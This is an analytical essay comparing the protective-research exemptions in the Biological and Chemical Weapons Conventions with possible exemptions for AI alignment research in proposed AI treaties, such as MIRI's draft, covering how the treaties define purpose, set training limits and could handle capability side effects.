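# Protective-Purpose Exemptions in the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions as a Precedent for Exempting Alignment Research

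## What the conventions ban and why they leave room for protection

Almost every state has given up disease and poison as weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. Neither treaty bans the underlying agents outright. A government may hold nerve agent or anthrax bacteria if it uses them to work out how to protect people from an attack. The two conventions are therefore an obvious precedent for a treaty that would restrict research on artificial intelligence but exempt research on making it safe.

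The conventions exempt protective work because some of it requires the dangerous agents themselves. Engineers can do much of their work on a gas mask or a detector with harmless substitutes, but they cannot be sure that a filter stops sarin until someone has tested it against sarin. Vaccine developers need the microbe, or parts of it, for the same reason. A ban without this exemption would leave soldiers and civilians with unproven equipment against anyone who ignored the ban. But the staff of a laboratory that makes sarin to test masks know how to make more, and from outside the laboratory may look much like a small weapons laboratory.

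Giving up the weapons also made protection matter more. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but some governments joined it on the condition that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a commentary on the CWC, describes the protocol as a ban on first use for the United States. The CWC went further by forbidding its members to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", which rules out retaliation even against an attacker that never joined the treaty. A state that can no longer threaten to retaliate with chemical weapons has lost one way of deterring an attack, so it has to rely more on masks, alarms and antidotes.

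### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026). It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty has 15 articles, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* page counts 189 member states and four more that have signed but not ratified it. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification, nor weapons and equipment for delivering them. Article I does not mention use, but a 1996 review conference of the members confirmed that using a biological weapon violates the treaty.

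The drafters knew that the items they were banning had legitimate uses. As Rissanen explains in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, they therefore let states keep these items for making medicines and vaccines and for defending against biological attack, so whether work was lawful depended on its purpose.

No inspectorate enforces that line. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, and a United Nations background paper (2025) lists a duty to cooperate with any investigation the Council then opens. Neither route has settled much. Cuba tried consultation in 1997, alleging that an American crop-spraying aircraft had released a crop pest over the island. Of the twelve members that sent in their views, nine thought the evidence did not support Cuba, while China and Vietnam thought it allowed no definite conclusion. The Security Council route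 became prominent later, when Russia falsely alleged that Ukrainian laboratories were doing biological weapons research. Barry de Vries, in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), points out that such allegations do not lead to independent fact-finding, which leaves the procedure open to misuse.

Until the late 1960s, diplomats handled chemical and biological weapons together, as the Geneva Protocol did. In 1969 Britain proposed separating them and banning biological weapons first. Most delegations showed little enthusiasm for the idea until 25 November, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union still objected, arguing that a ban on biological weapons alone might speed up the chemical arms race. In March 1971 it changed its position and submitted its own draft ban on biological weapons. By August it had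 agreed on a joint text with the United States.

The Biological Weapons Convention probably lacks verification partly because armies thought they were giving up little. Several countries had used chemical weapons on a large scale in the First World War, whereas the biological attacks of that war, as Rissanen recounts, amounted to German agents trying to infect livestock. Governments could renounce a weapon of doubtful value without demanding much proof that others had done the same. But at least one member, the Soviet Union, ran a huge offensive programme from the treaty's early days until 1992, even though it was one of the treaty's three depositaries. Members have since tried to add verification, but negotiations on a protocol collapsed in 2001 when the United States blocked it. A working group set up in 2022 resumed the effort, though de Vries, writing for the Lieber Institute, thought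 it unlikely to agree on recommendations before the 2027 review conference.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

In Article IX of the BWC, members promised to keep negotiating on a chemical weapons ban, and the preamble of the CWC refers to that promise. The ban took another two decades. States signed the CWC in Paris in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. As of September 2025, only four states remained outside it: Israel, which has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan. Members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do so. They must also destroy any they have.

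That last duty largely explains why this treaty came with inspectors. Members declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tons, and 14 states declared 97 production facilities between them, according to the background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A government that destroys its own arsenal wants to know that its rivals are destroying theirs. It also has to worry about ordinary industry, since civilian plants make some chemicals that can be turned into weapons. The negotiators therefore created the OPCW in The Hague, which receives each member's declarations and sends inspectors to check them, under rules that fill about a hundred pages of annex.

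By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections connected with chemical weapons and their destruction, and 4,891 at industrial sites in more than 80 countries. In July 2023 it confirmed that the United States, the last member with a declared stockpile, had finished destroying it. The treaty also allows any member to demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none has ever done so. The target cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection.

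This is a far stronger system than anything in the BWC, but it works best on what governments choose to declare. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) records that Syrian officials had deliberately left important parts of the programme out of their declaration, and that Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons after the country joined. Inspectors reported year after year that the declaration was wrong, but they could not make the government correct it. They got wider access only after that government fell in December 2024, and in August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

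The records of the two conventions suggest that how well a ban holds depends on how much states want the weapon as well as on who checks compliance. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the BWC's meetings, accepts that the convention lacks institutions and formal verification, but observes that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared. Chemical weapons, meanwhile, have killed people in Syria despite monitoring by the OPCW, the CWC's inspectorate. This does not count as evidence against inspection, because the two kinds of weapon differ too much in their military appeal.

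The CWC sorts the chemicals that need monitoring into three lists, called schedules, based mainly on how useful each chemical is for making weapons compared with its other uses.

| | What the list contains | Peaceful use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemical weapons agents and their close precursors | Little or none | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin |
| Schedule 2 | Other toxic chemicals and precursors that pose a significant risk | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Amiton, thiodiglycol (a precursor of mustard gas) |
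| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with a weapons history or weapons potential that industry may make in bulk | Large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |

The treaty controls Schedule 1 chemicals most tightly, limiting how much of them a country may hold and where it may make them. The OPCW's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* states explicitly that the schedules only identify chemicals for verification, so they do not define what a chemical weapon is. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends it for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it appears on a list. This matters because lists go out of date. The addition of new families of nerve agent to Schedule 1 took effect in June 2020, but making those agents for use as weapons was already illegal.

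The CWC includes protection in its definition of permitted purposes and also recognizes it as a right in Article X. Under that article, nothing in the treaty impedes a member's right to research, develop, produce, acquire, transfer or use means of protection against chemical weapons for permitted purposes. Members also undertake to exchange protective equipment and knowledge as fully as possible, and a member that faces a chemical attack or the threat of one can request help, such as detectors, decontaminants and antidotes. The BWC has no comparable article on defensive research and permits it through a few words in Article I.

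As a condition of the right, Article X requires each member to send the OPCW information about its protective programme every year. According to the U.S. government analysis, this is meant to increase confidence that nobody is using a protective programme for prohibited work, such as developing new chemical weapons. So the negotiators saw that their exemption could be misused, and they required disclosure in response. In Britain, for example, the defence laboratory at Porton Down houses the country's main permitted plant for Schedule 1 chemicals. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that OPCW inspectors visited the plant in 2025 and left no issue unresolved, and that the government submitted its report on chemical defence work that April.

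### The same problem in AI research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. One of the main purposes of a treaty limiting AI research would be to allow time for this work, so that methods of controlling powerful systems could catch up with methods of building them. If the treaty also stopped alignment research, the delay would bring nobody much closer to a safe system. This is the argument for an alignment exemption, a provision that allows alignment research the treaty would otherwise restrict.

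Some alignment methods also make the systems they are applied to more capable. A capability effect is an increase in what an AI system can do, or a fall in the cost of building it, that results from research done for another purpose. A familiar example is training on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers adjust the first model until its answers score well. Alignment researchers helped to develop this method because human aims are hard to write down as rules. It also helped to turn programs that only continued a piece of text into assistants that follow instructions, and it can make a small model more useful than a much larger one trained without it. It is debatable whether the training adds new abilities or only brings out what the model had already learned, but either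 would be a problem for a treaty meant to limit what AI systems can do in practice.

The comparison with chemical defence is close on access to dangerous material, though looser in another respect. A researcher testing whether a control method works on a very capable system will at some point need such a system, much as a mask maker needs sarin to test a mask. Limits on quantity, place and personnel are at least the right kind of rule for such access.

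The analogy is much looser on capability effects. A better gas mask could protect the troops of an army that planned to use sarin, but it does not make the sarin more lethal, and inspectors can count the sarin separately from the masks. An alignment method may become part of the system that the treaty is meant to restrain, and once published it is available to every developer, including those with no interest in safety. A rule that kept experiments small and well guarded would not prevent this unless it also covered the results. Good intentions would not prevent it either, because a method can increase capabilities even if nobody meant it to.

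It is therefore unclear how far the precedent applies to alignment research. The wording of the two conventions and the history of declarations, inspections and violations under them are documented, but no treaty restricting AI research is in force, and the published drafts of one contain no clauses taken from the conventions' protective exemptions. Any claim about what in alignment research would correspond to a tonne of nerve agent or an inspected laboratory, including the comparisons above, is an inference by analogy.

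## What drafts of an AI treaty say about safety research

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a full draft of a treaty to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of AI training runs and restrict some AI research, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

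Several provisions of the draft treaty are modelled on the CWC, including challenge inspections and part of the procedure for settling disputes. The draft has neither the CWC's exemption for protective purposes nor an equivalent for alignment research. Yet its possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, and a settled consensus that the field's methods work. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also lists progress in safety research as a possible condition for relaxing a treaty, but says that how to tell when there has been enough is an open problem. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, describes the treaty as buying time for "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds". How much of that research could go ahead would depend on the treaty's general limits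 on training and research, and on permissions from its officials.

### Limits on training

Article IV sorts training runs by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during the run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from U.S. and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
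| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen H100s, which are widely used AI chips, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Together they cost around $500,000 in 2025. The ban begins slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

Much alignment work would fit under these limits. The draft lets people keep using existing models, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers could test those models and examine their internal workings without training anything, and they could also retrain them to some extent. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word fragment of text. Retraining a model of 100 billion parameters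 on a billion fragments would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, well below the reporting threshold. Methods in which the model learns from large numbers of its own answers can require much more computation.

Above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency. This is awkward for alignment research, which consists largely of inventing techniques. A researcher with a new method for training models to be honest could not test it at that scale until the agency listed it, and could offer only small experiments as evidence for listing it. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, so small experiments might miss the problems that matter most.

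Article IV allows the agency to authorize "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carveout could permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This is the closest the draft comes to an alignment exemption, but safety evaluations only test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly. Research on correcting these problems would have to qualify as one of the other activities the Director-General considers safe. Either the United States or China could veto a carveout. A government would therefore need permission before starting the work, whereas the CWC gives governments a right to do protective work and a duty to report on it.

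No other article explicitly exempts alignment research. Article II presumes that work over a limit aims to create superintelligence unless the agency has authorized it, which makes matters harder for anyone who exceeds a limit with good intentions. Article III sets up the treaty's institutions and lets them change which research is restricted, with no special rule for safety. Article XIII provides for safety tests, but the agency's own officials would run them on models that others had trained, mainly to decide whether the treaty's limits needed changing.

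### Two wordings of the research ban

Limits on training would weaken if people kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP could achieve what had taken 10²⁴ at the start. A single invention can also cut the computation needed suddenly, as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did by about sevenfold according to the same estimate. Article VIII therefore restricts research as well as training, and is the article most likely to cover alignment methods that also improve capabilities.

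MIRI has published two versions of a draft AI treaty that restricts research. The earlier version accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop or use. The article sets no minimum size for the improvement. The later version, a report, restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or that would undermine verification. This includes a new training method if it would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation required.

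Neither version mentions particular alignment methods. The table below infers how each wording would apply to some of the main ones.

| Alignment method | Wording published with the book | Wording in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Restricted if a new version makes models more capable or cheaper to build | Restricted only if the gain is large |
| Using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, then training on those judgments | Restricted | Probably restricted, because success would help developers train models beyond human level |
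| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | Free, unless the findings improve training | Free, unless the findings improve training a great deal |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour, or monitoring them in use | Free | Free |
| Designing safer AI that does not rely on machine learning | Always restricted | Restricted if it would bring superintelligence materially closer |

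The two wordings differ most on designs outside machine learning. Some researchers hope to replace neural networks, whose workings nobody fully understands, with systems whose safety they can prove. Finke describes a plan to extract algorithms from a trained network and prove that they meet safety requirements, and gives it as an example of progress that might justify relaxing a treaty. If officials counted the resulting systems as a new kind of AI, the book's wording would restrict this work however little it added to capabilities.

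The report's article looks more lenient than the book's, but its commentary is stricter. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues extend the ban to "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train" and to any that might raise their capabilities, which is close to the book's standard. An official who followed the article would probably allow a modest improvement to training on human feedback, but one who followed the commentary would not. MIRI's team has conceded in replies to readers that it does not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. Even with a clear threshold, officials would have to predict how much a project would increase capabilities before anyone had done the research.

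Under both wordings, a Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning that governments allow and monitor it, or prohibited. Governments may not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. The article contains no test for choosing between the two categories. Officials could create something close to an exemption by classifying all alignment research as controlled, but they could also reverse that decision.

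Article IX concerns enforcement and would probably affect alignment researchers whichever category they fell into. Each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with people working in areas close to restricted research and to punish violations. The Research Controls division would organize further checks, such as monitoring where these people work. The United States and China would conduct any interviews with the researchers and supply any auditors placed inside organizations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. The alignment team of a former AI company would fit that description well. The version of Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* also provided for monitoring researchers' whereabouts, which the later report dropped. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps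 hundreds are critical to frontier development.

Article IX would require governments to provide secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries that count as restricted research. This duty would suit alignment research particularly well, because a team whose safety method unexpectedly made models far more capable would have an alternative to publishing it or keeping quiet.

### Audits, quotas and pauses

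Other proposals would slow or supervise AI development without a general ban on research, so safety work needs an exemption less. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in 2025, would require audits of AI development above a threshold of computing power. Alignment projects below that threshold would not be audited, while larger ones would be treated like any other project. The forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out* cites nuclear regulation as an example of a numerical risk limit, where the U.S. regulator aims to keep the yearly chance of damage to a reactor core below one in 10,000.

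The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would go further and require companies to do safety research. Its proposals concern American law, although it regards them as promising for an international agreement too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) sets out four options, each of which treats safety research differently:

- A temporary pause would send all of a company's computing power to customers. The group would like to reserve some for safety research even then, but thinks this would complicate a measure meant to be simple.
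- Minimum shares would commit, for example, 70% of computing power to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
- An age limit would bar companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research. The group would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemption if companies exploited it.
- A limit on risk would let outside assessors judge how dangerous each company's activities were, with a maximum of, for example, 1% existential risk per month. Safety research would benefit to the extent that it lowered the assessors' estimate.

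The 25% share raises the same problem as an alignment exemption, since a company could label its ordinary research as safety work. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart, because companies know more than the regulator and most projects will probably mix the two. It would instead require companies to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for all of the work and give its competitors the benefits.

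Publication could, however, lead companies to keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to protect their secrets, which would make the research less relevant. The group therefore suggests starting at about 5%, a share small enough to be harmless even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it once the rules work. It would also let auditors approve redactions, as long as any advance in capabilities was still published.

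This safeguard conflicts with the MIRI draft, which forbids publishing prohibited research. If a treaty aims to stop capabilities from advancing anywhere, publishing a safety method that also makes models more capable spreads the harm. Publication deters cheating because companies compete with each other, but it doesn't stop researchers from advancing capabilities by accident. Publication could even help countries outside the treaty.

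Other proposals share the aim of moving resources toward safety. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests setting risk thresholds for automated AI research. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to move resources from the risky activity into wider use of AI or into research that makes automation safer. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists in its section headings the principles that Amodei later proposed for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His plan would leave safety research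 legal, though a speed limit on AI-run research might need an exception for AI systems working on alignment.

An American bill comes closer to MIRI's approach. The bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no exemption for safety research. The full text may contain one, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that it was not yet public when they announced the bill.

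The summary defines superintelligence broadly enough to include AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, or could easily be modified to match it. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Removing them would require something like alignment research, so the sponsors seem to expect some of it to continue under government supervision. Independent researchers would still have a strong reason to want written permission, because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

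### How wide an exemption should be

Scher and colleagues do not discuss an alignment exemption as such, but their reasons for restricting research are also reasons to keep such an exemption narrow. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and accept them only because better algorithms would defeat any limit on computing power. A wide exemption would permit many of those algorithms. They also think alignment may take decades, so they value gaining time over working fast. A team that needed more computing power could still apply for a carve-out.

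They are especially sceptical of building stronger AI systems to do alignment research. Early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, while better ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. Relying on this plan would be "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". An exemption wide enough to cover it would permit the systems the treaty is meant to prevent.

The case for a wide exemption starts from the usefulness of highly capable AI in safety research. The AI Futures Project argues that a month of delay is worth more once AI is capable enough to help with alignment. Some safety research also needs large amounts of computing power. On this view, if a treaty limited researchers to small or old models, much of the time it gained would go to less useful work. The group still takes the danger seriously. Writing on its behalf in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier,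 Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible. The group disagrees with MIRI mainly about whether people can get useful and safe work out of AI systems more capable than today's.

How much a wide exemption for safety research would advance AI capabilities is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that devoting 25% of a company's computing power to safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% to capabilities directly. In its example, only 5% goes to capabilities, so the side effects of safety research would double the effective total. The group offers no measurement to support the assumed figure. If safety research advanced capabilities much more than this, a quota for it could undo most of the slowdown.

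*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models what safety research could achieve in the extra time. In the paper, a company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research, which gradually lowers the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario, the final AI model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without protection, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. That takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Gan also compares a pause in which all computing power serves customers with one in which the power freed from capabilities research goes to safety. Only the second builds up protection during the delay.

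The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If safety research is much less productive than the group believes, a wide exemption would add little protection but would still advance AI capabilities.

None of these proposals would make a researcher's purpose the main test of what is allowed. MIRI's Article VIII would judge a project by its likely effects, and the AI Futures Project would check whether a company had published its work. The chemical and biological conventions first consider an activity's purpose, then limit what a good purpose can justify.

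## How purpose separates protection from weapons

Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". It does not list forbidden microbes. The wording, reproduced in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a laboratory cannot escape the ban by synthesizing a toxin instead of extracting it from a plant.

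The Biological Weapons Convention does not define "prophylactic" or "protective". Jozef Goldblat, an arms control scholar, summarized what the negotiators meant by them in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 1997. "Prophylactic" covered medical work such as diagnosis, treatment and immunization. "Protective" covered masks and clothing, filters for air and water, detectors and alarms, and decontamination equipment. It did not cover keeping biological agents to deter an attack or retaliate against one. Otherwise, a government could have called a whole arsenal protective because it deterred attacks.

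Article II of the CWC defines every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only while the types and quantities fit those purposes. It defines protective purposes as those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons". This covers protecting factory workers from a leak as well as soldiers from an attack. The word "directly" would make it hard to claim the exception for a project that might help with protection only later.

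For Schedule 1 chemicals, which have little or no peaceful use, Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex allows fewer purposes.

| Purpose | Toxic chemicals in general | Schedule 1 chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Yes | Yes |
| Protective | Yes | Yes |
| Industrial, agricultural or other peaceful | Yes | No |
| Military, if the use does not depend on toxicity (fuels, for example) | Yes | No |
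| Law enforcement, including riot control | Yes | No |

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives protective work less freedom than medical research. A laboratory may synthesize less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for medical research without declaring it, but the convention's annex explicitly excludes protective work from this exception. The treaty gives no reason. Perhaps the negotiators thought a defence laboratory was more likely than a hospital to turn a small sample into a weapon.

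### The general purpose criterion

Specialists call this kind of rule a general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical or biological agent is illegal unless a permitted purpose justifies both the type of substance and the amount. A defence laboratory can meet the criterion with a few grams of sarin for testing mask filters, but it would struggle to justify several hundred kilograms, because filter tests do not need that much. The U.S. government illustrates the requirement on type with law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose, though police may not use nerve gas to catch escaping prisoners.

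The criterion covers substances that nobody has listed or even invented. According to the U.S. analysis, the CWC's definition is meant to cover all "known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" that permitted purposes cannot justify. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, and water companies use it in bulk, but a barrel of it becomes a chemical weapon when someone intends to drop it on a town. The CWC extends this reasoning to factories, so a plant can count as a weapons production facility if it makes an unlisted chemical that is useful for weapons and has no permitted use above one tonne a year.

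Under both conventions, whoever holds the material needs a justification for it. The CWC treats a toxic chemical as a weapon by default, with an exception for permitted purposes. The BWC's phrase "no justification" also implies that the holder needs one, but it makes it easier for an accused government to defend itself, since its accusers would have to rule out every peaceful explanation. Neither text specifies who must prove what in a dispute.

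The conventions differ more in who reviews the justification. Members of the CWC report to the OPCW, and for declared Schedule 1 plants they must state why they used each chemical. At the smaller plants, inspectors check whether the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". The BWC has no equivalent, so governments judge their own programmes and each other's. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a Cold War assessment by the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency, applied the treaty's test and judged that the size and scope of the Soviet effort exceeded anything peaceful purposes could reasonably justify. That judgment was right, but it came from the Soviet Union's main rival, and no neutral body could confirm it.

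The size of a national programme can show that it is offensive, but it is rarely possible to tell the purpose of a single experiment from the experiment alone. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* describes a 1970 attempt to find features that separate offensive from defensive research. The study concluded that people judge an experiment largely by what they know or suspect about the national programme around it. This reasoning is circular, because an analyst who distrusts a country will read its experiments as offensive and then treat them as grounds for distrust. Soviet weapons scientists, today's defence laboratories and civilian medical researchers have all used the same techniques, often on the same microbes. In 1984 the legal scholar Richard Falk complained that a distinction based only on intent invited and concealed abuse. A Pentagon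 official replied that a better definition would be "extremely difficult - if not impossible - to develop".

Governments have therefore tried to judge the purpose of research from the facility where it is done. In 1993 a U.S. military intelligence centre compared weapons plants with legitimate ones on 40 features, including security, waste treatment and air pressure. These features seem to have distinguished the two reasonably well. But the comparison covered whole facilities, and it would help less with a small research project inside a laboratory that also does genuine defensive work.

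More precise definitions can reassure honest laboratories, but they also show dishonest ones how to stay within the letter of the rules. When negotiations on a protocol to the BWC began in 1995, Russia argued that the protocol should define the convention's key terms and set out which activities were permitted. Ward (2004) thought Russia was apparently trying to create legal "safe harbors" for weapons work it was still doing.

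Negotiators in the BWC Ad Hoc Group had trouble even describing defensive work. One draft left open whether members would declare activities "for the direct purpose of protecting or defending" against biological weapons or activities "to directly protect or directly defend" against them. The first wording clearly depends on the aim of the work, while the second could also depend on whether the work actually protects anyone.

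### Delivery devices and research

The second paragraph of the BWC's Article I bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins ...", with no exception for protection. Enemark argues in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that the choice of "designed" over "intended" is critical, because it makes legality depend on how the object was engineered, whatever the owner's motive. A rifle used to stir paint was still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, even a museum run by a member government could not lawfully keep a biological bomb.

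James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, has explained that the rule is so strict because countries could otherwise have built the components of an entire weapon in the name of defence. The history of biological weapons suggests another reason. According to *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, they gained their status as weapons of mass destruction when British and American researchers discovered during the Second World War how much airborne transmission mattered. A device that spreads microbes through the air may therefore be the most dangerous part of the weapon, and developing a vaccine does not require building a bomb.

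American law is looser. Enemark points out that a 1990 statute exempts delivery systems as well as agents if their purpose is protective, which may explain why U.S. officials later thought they could build a bomblet for threat assessment research. The CWC also classifies munitions by their design. An empty spray tank counts as a chemical weapon if it was designed specifically to spread toxic chemicals, but an ordinary artillery gun does not, even though it can fire chemical shells.

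The BWC is more permissive at the earliest stage of a weapons programme. Article I's list of banned acts begins with development and does not mention research. Britain's draft treaty of July 1969 would have banned "research aimed at production" of the forbidden agents and weapons. An earlier British paper proposed giving civilian health authorities access to any research that might arouse suspicion and opening such work to international investigation. American and Soviet diplomats left the word "research" out of the final text. The CWC does not list research among its banned acts either, and it names research as a permitted purpose.

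The omission left governments to decide for themselves how far defensive research could go. A U.S. directive of November 1969 confined the country's biological programme to defence but allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of agents where necessary to work out defences. In 1989 the commander of the U.S. Army's infectious disease institute told the Senate that the BWC prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. By the mid-2000s, according to Enemark, American agencies were doing or planning research in those areas. The treaty's wording had not changed. The BWC bans development, but governments have not agreed where research ends and development begins.

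### What adding Novichok to the list changed

Listing a chemical in the CWC's schedules can add controls that a purpose test alone does not. For example, Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War, were not on the schedules for years. The treaty's general ban already covered hostile use, such as the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England. But a government that made the agents to test masks or antidotes did not have to declare the work under the Schedule 1 rules or follow the special limits on Schedule 1 chemicals.

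Canada, the Netherlands and the United States put forward one proposal to change the list, and Russia put forward others. The members approved changes on 27 November 2019, to take effect on 7 June 2020. According to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a government already working with the new chemicals at an undeclared facility had until 2 October 2020 to declare the facility. Its first report on past activities needed to cover only work since 7 June. Inspectors who saw work with the new chemicals at a declared plant before that report was due would record it for future monitoring, without legal consequences at that stage.

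The listing probably also made the ban on these agents harder to overlook. In its analysis, the U.S. government had expected most members to focus on the schedules when deciding what counted as a chemical weapon.

Delays in updating a list of dangerous methods would matter more in an AI treaty than they do in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's Director-General had evaluated the first proposal to list Novichok agents by 14 December 2018, almost 18 months before the change took effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall to about a fifth in 18 months. A general purpose criterion would cover a new method immediately, but officials would still need some way to learn that the method existed.

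### Judging alignment research by its purpose

No treaty applies such a criterion to AI. An analogous treaty would ban AI research of types and on scales that neither alignment nor another permitted purpose could justify. A team would have to explain why its question required a model of that kind and size. This requirement would suit researchers who test existing models for deception or trace how a model arrives at an answer. They usually produce a warning or an explanation, which an outsider can compare with the stated purpose much as an inspector can compare a stock of sarin with a programme of mask tests.

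The purpose criterion fits badly when the product is a better-trained model. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe alignment methods as "purpose-agnostic tools". They are concerned about censorship, because the training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 questions that their models must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann do not measure gains in capability, but the same reasoning applies to them, because once other people have a method, the inventor's purpose no longer determines what it does.

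The best-known evidence of a capability effect comes from training on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Applying the method to the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used in GPT-3's original training.

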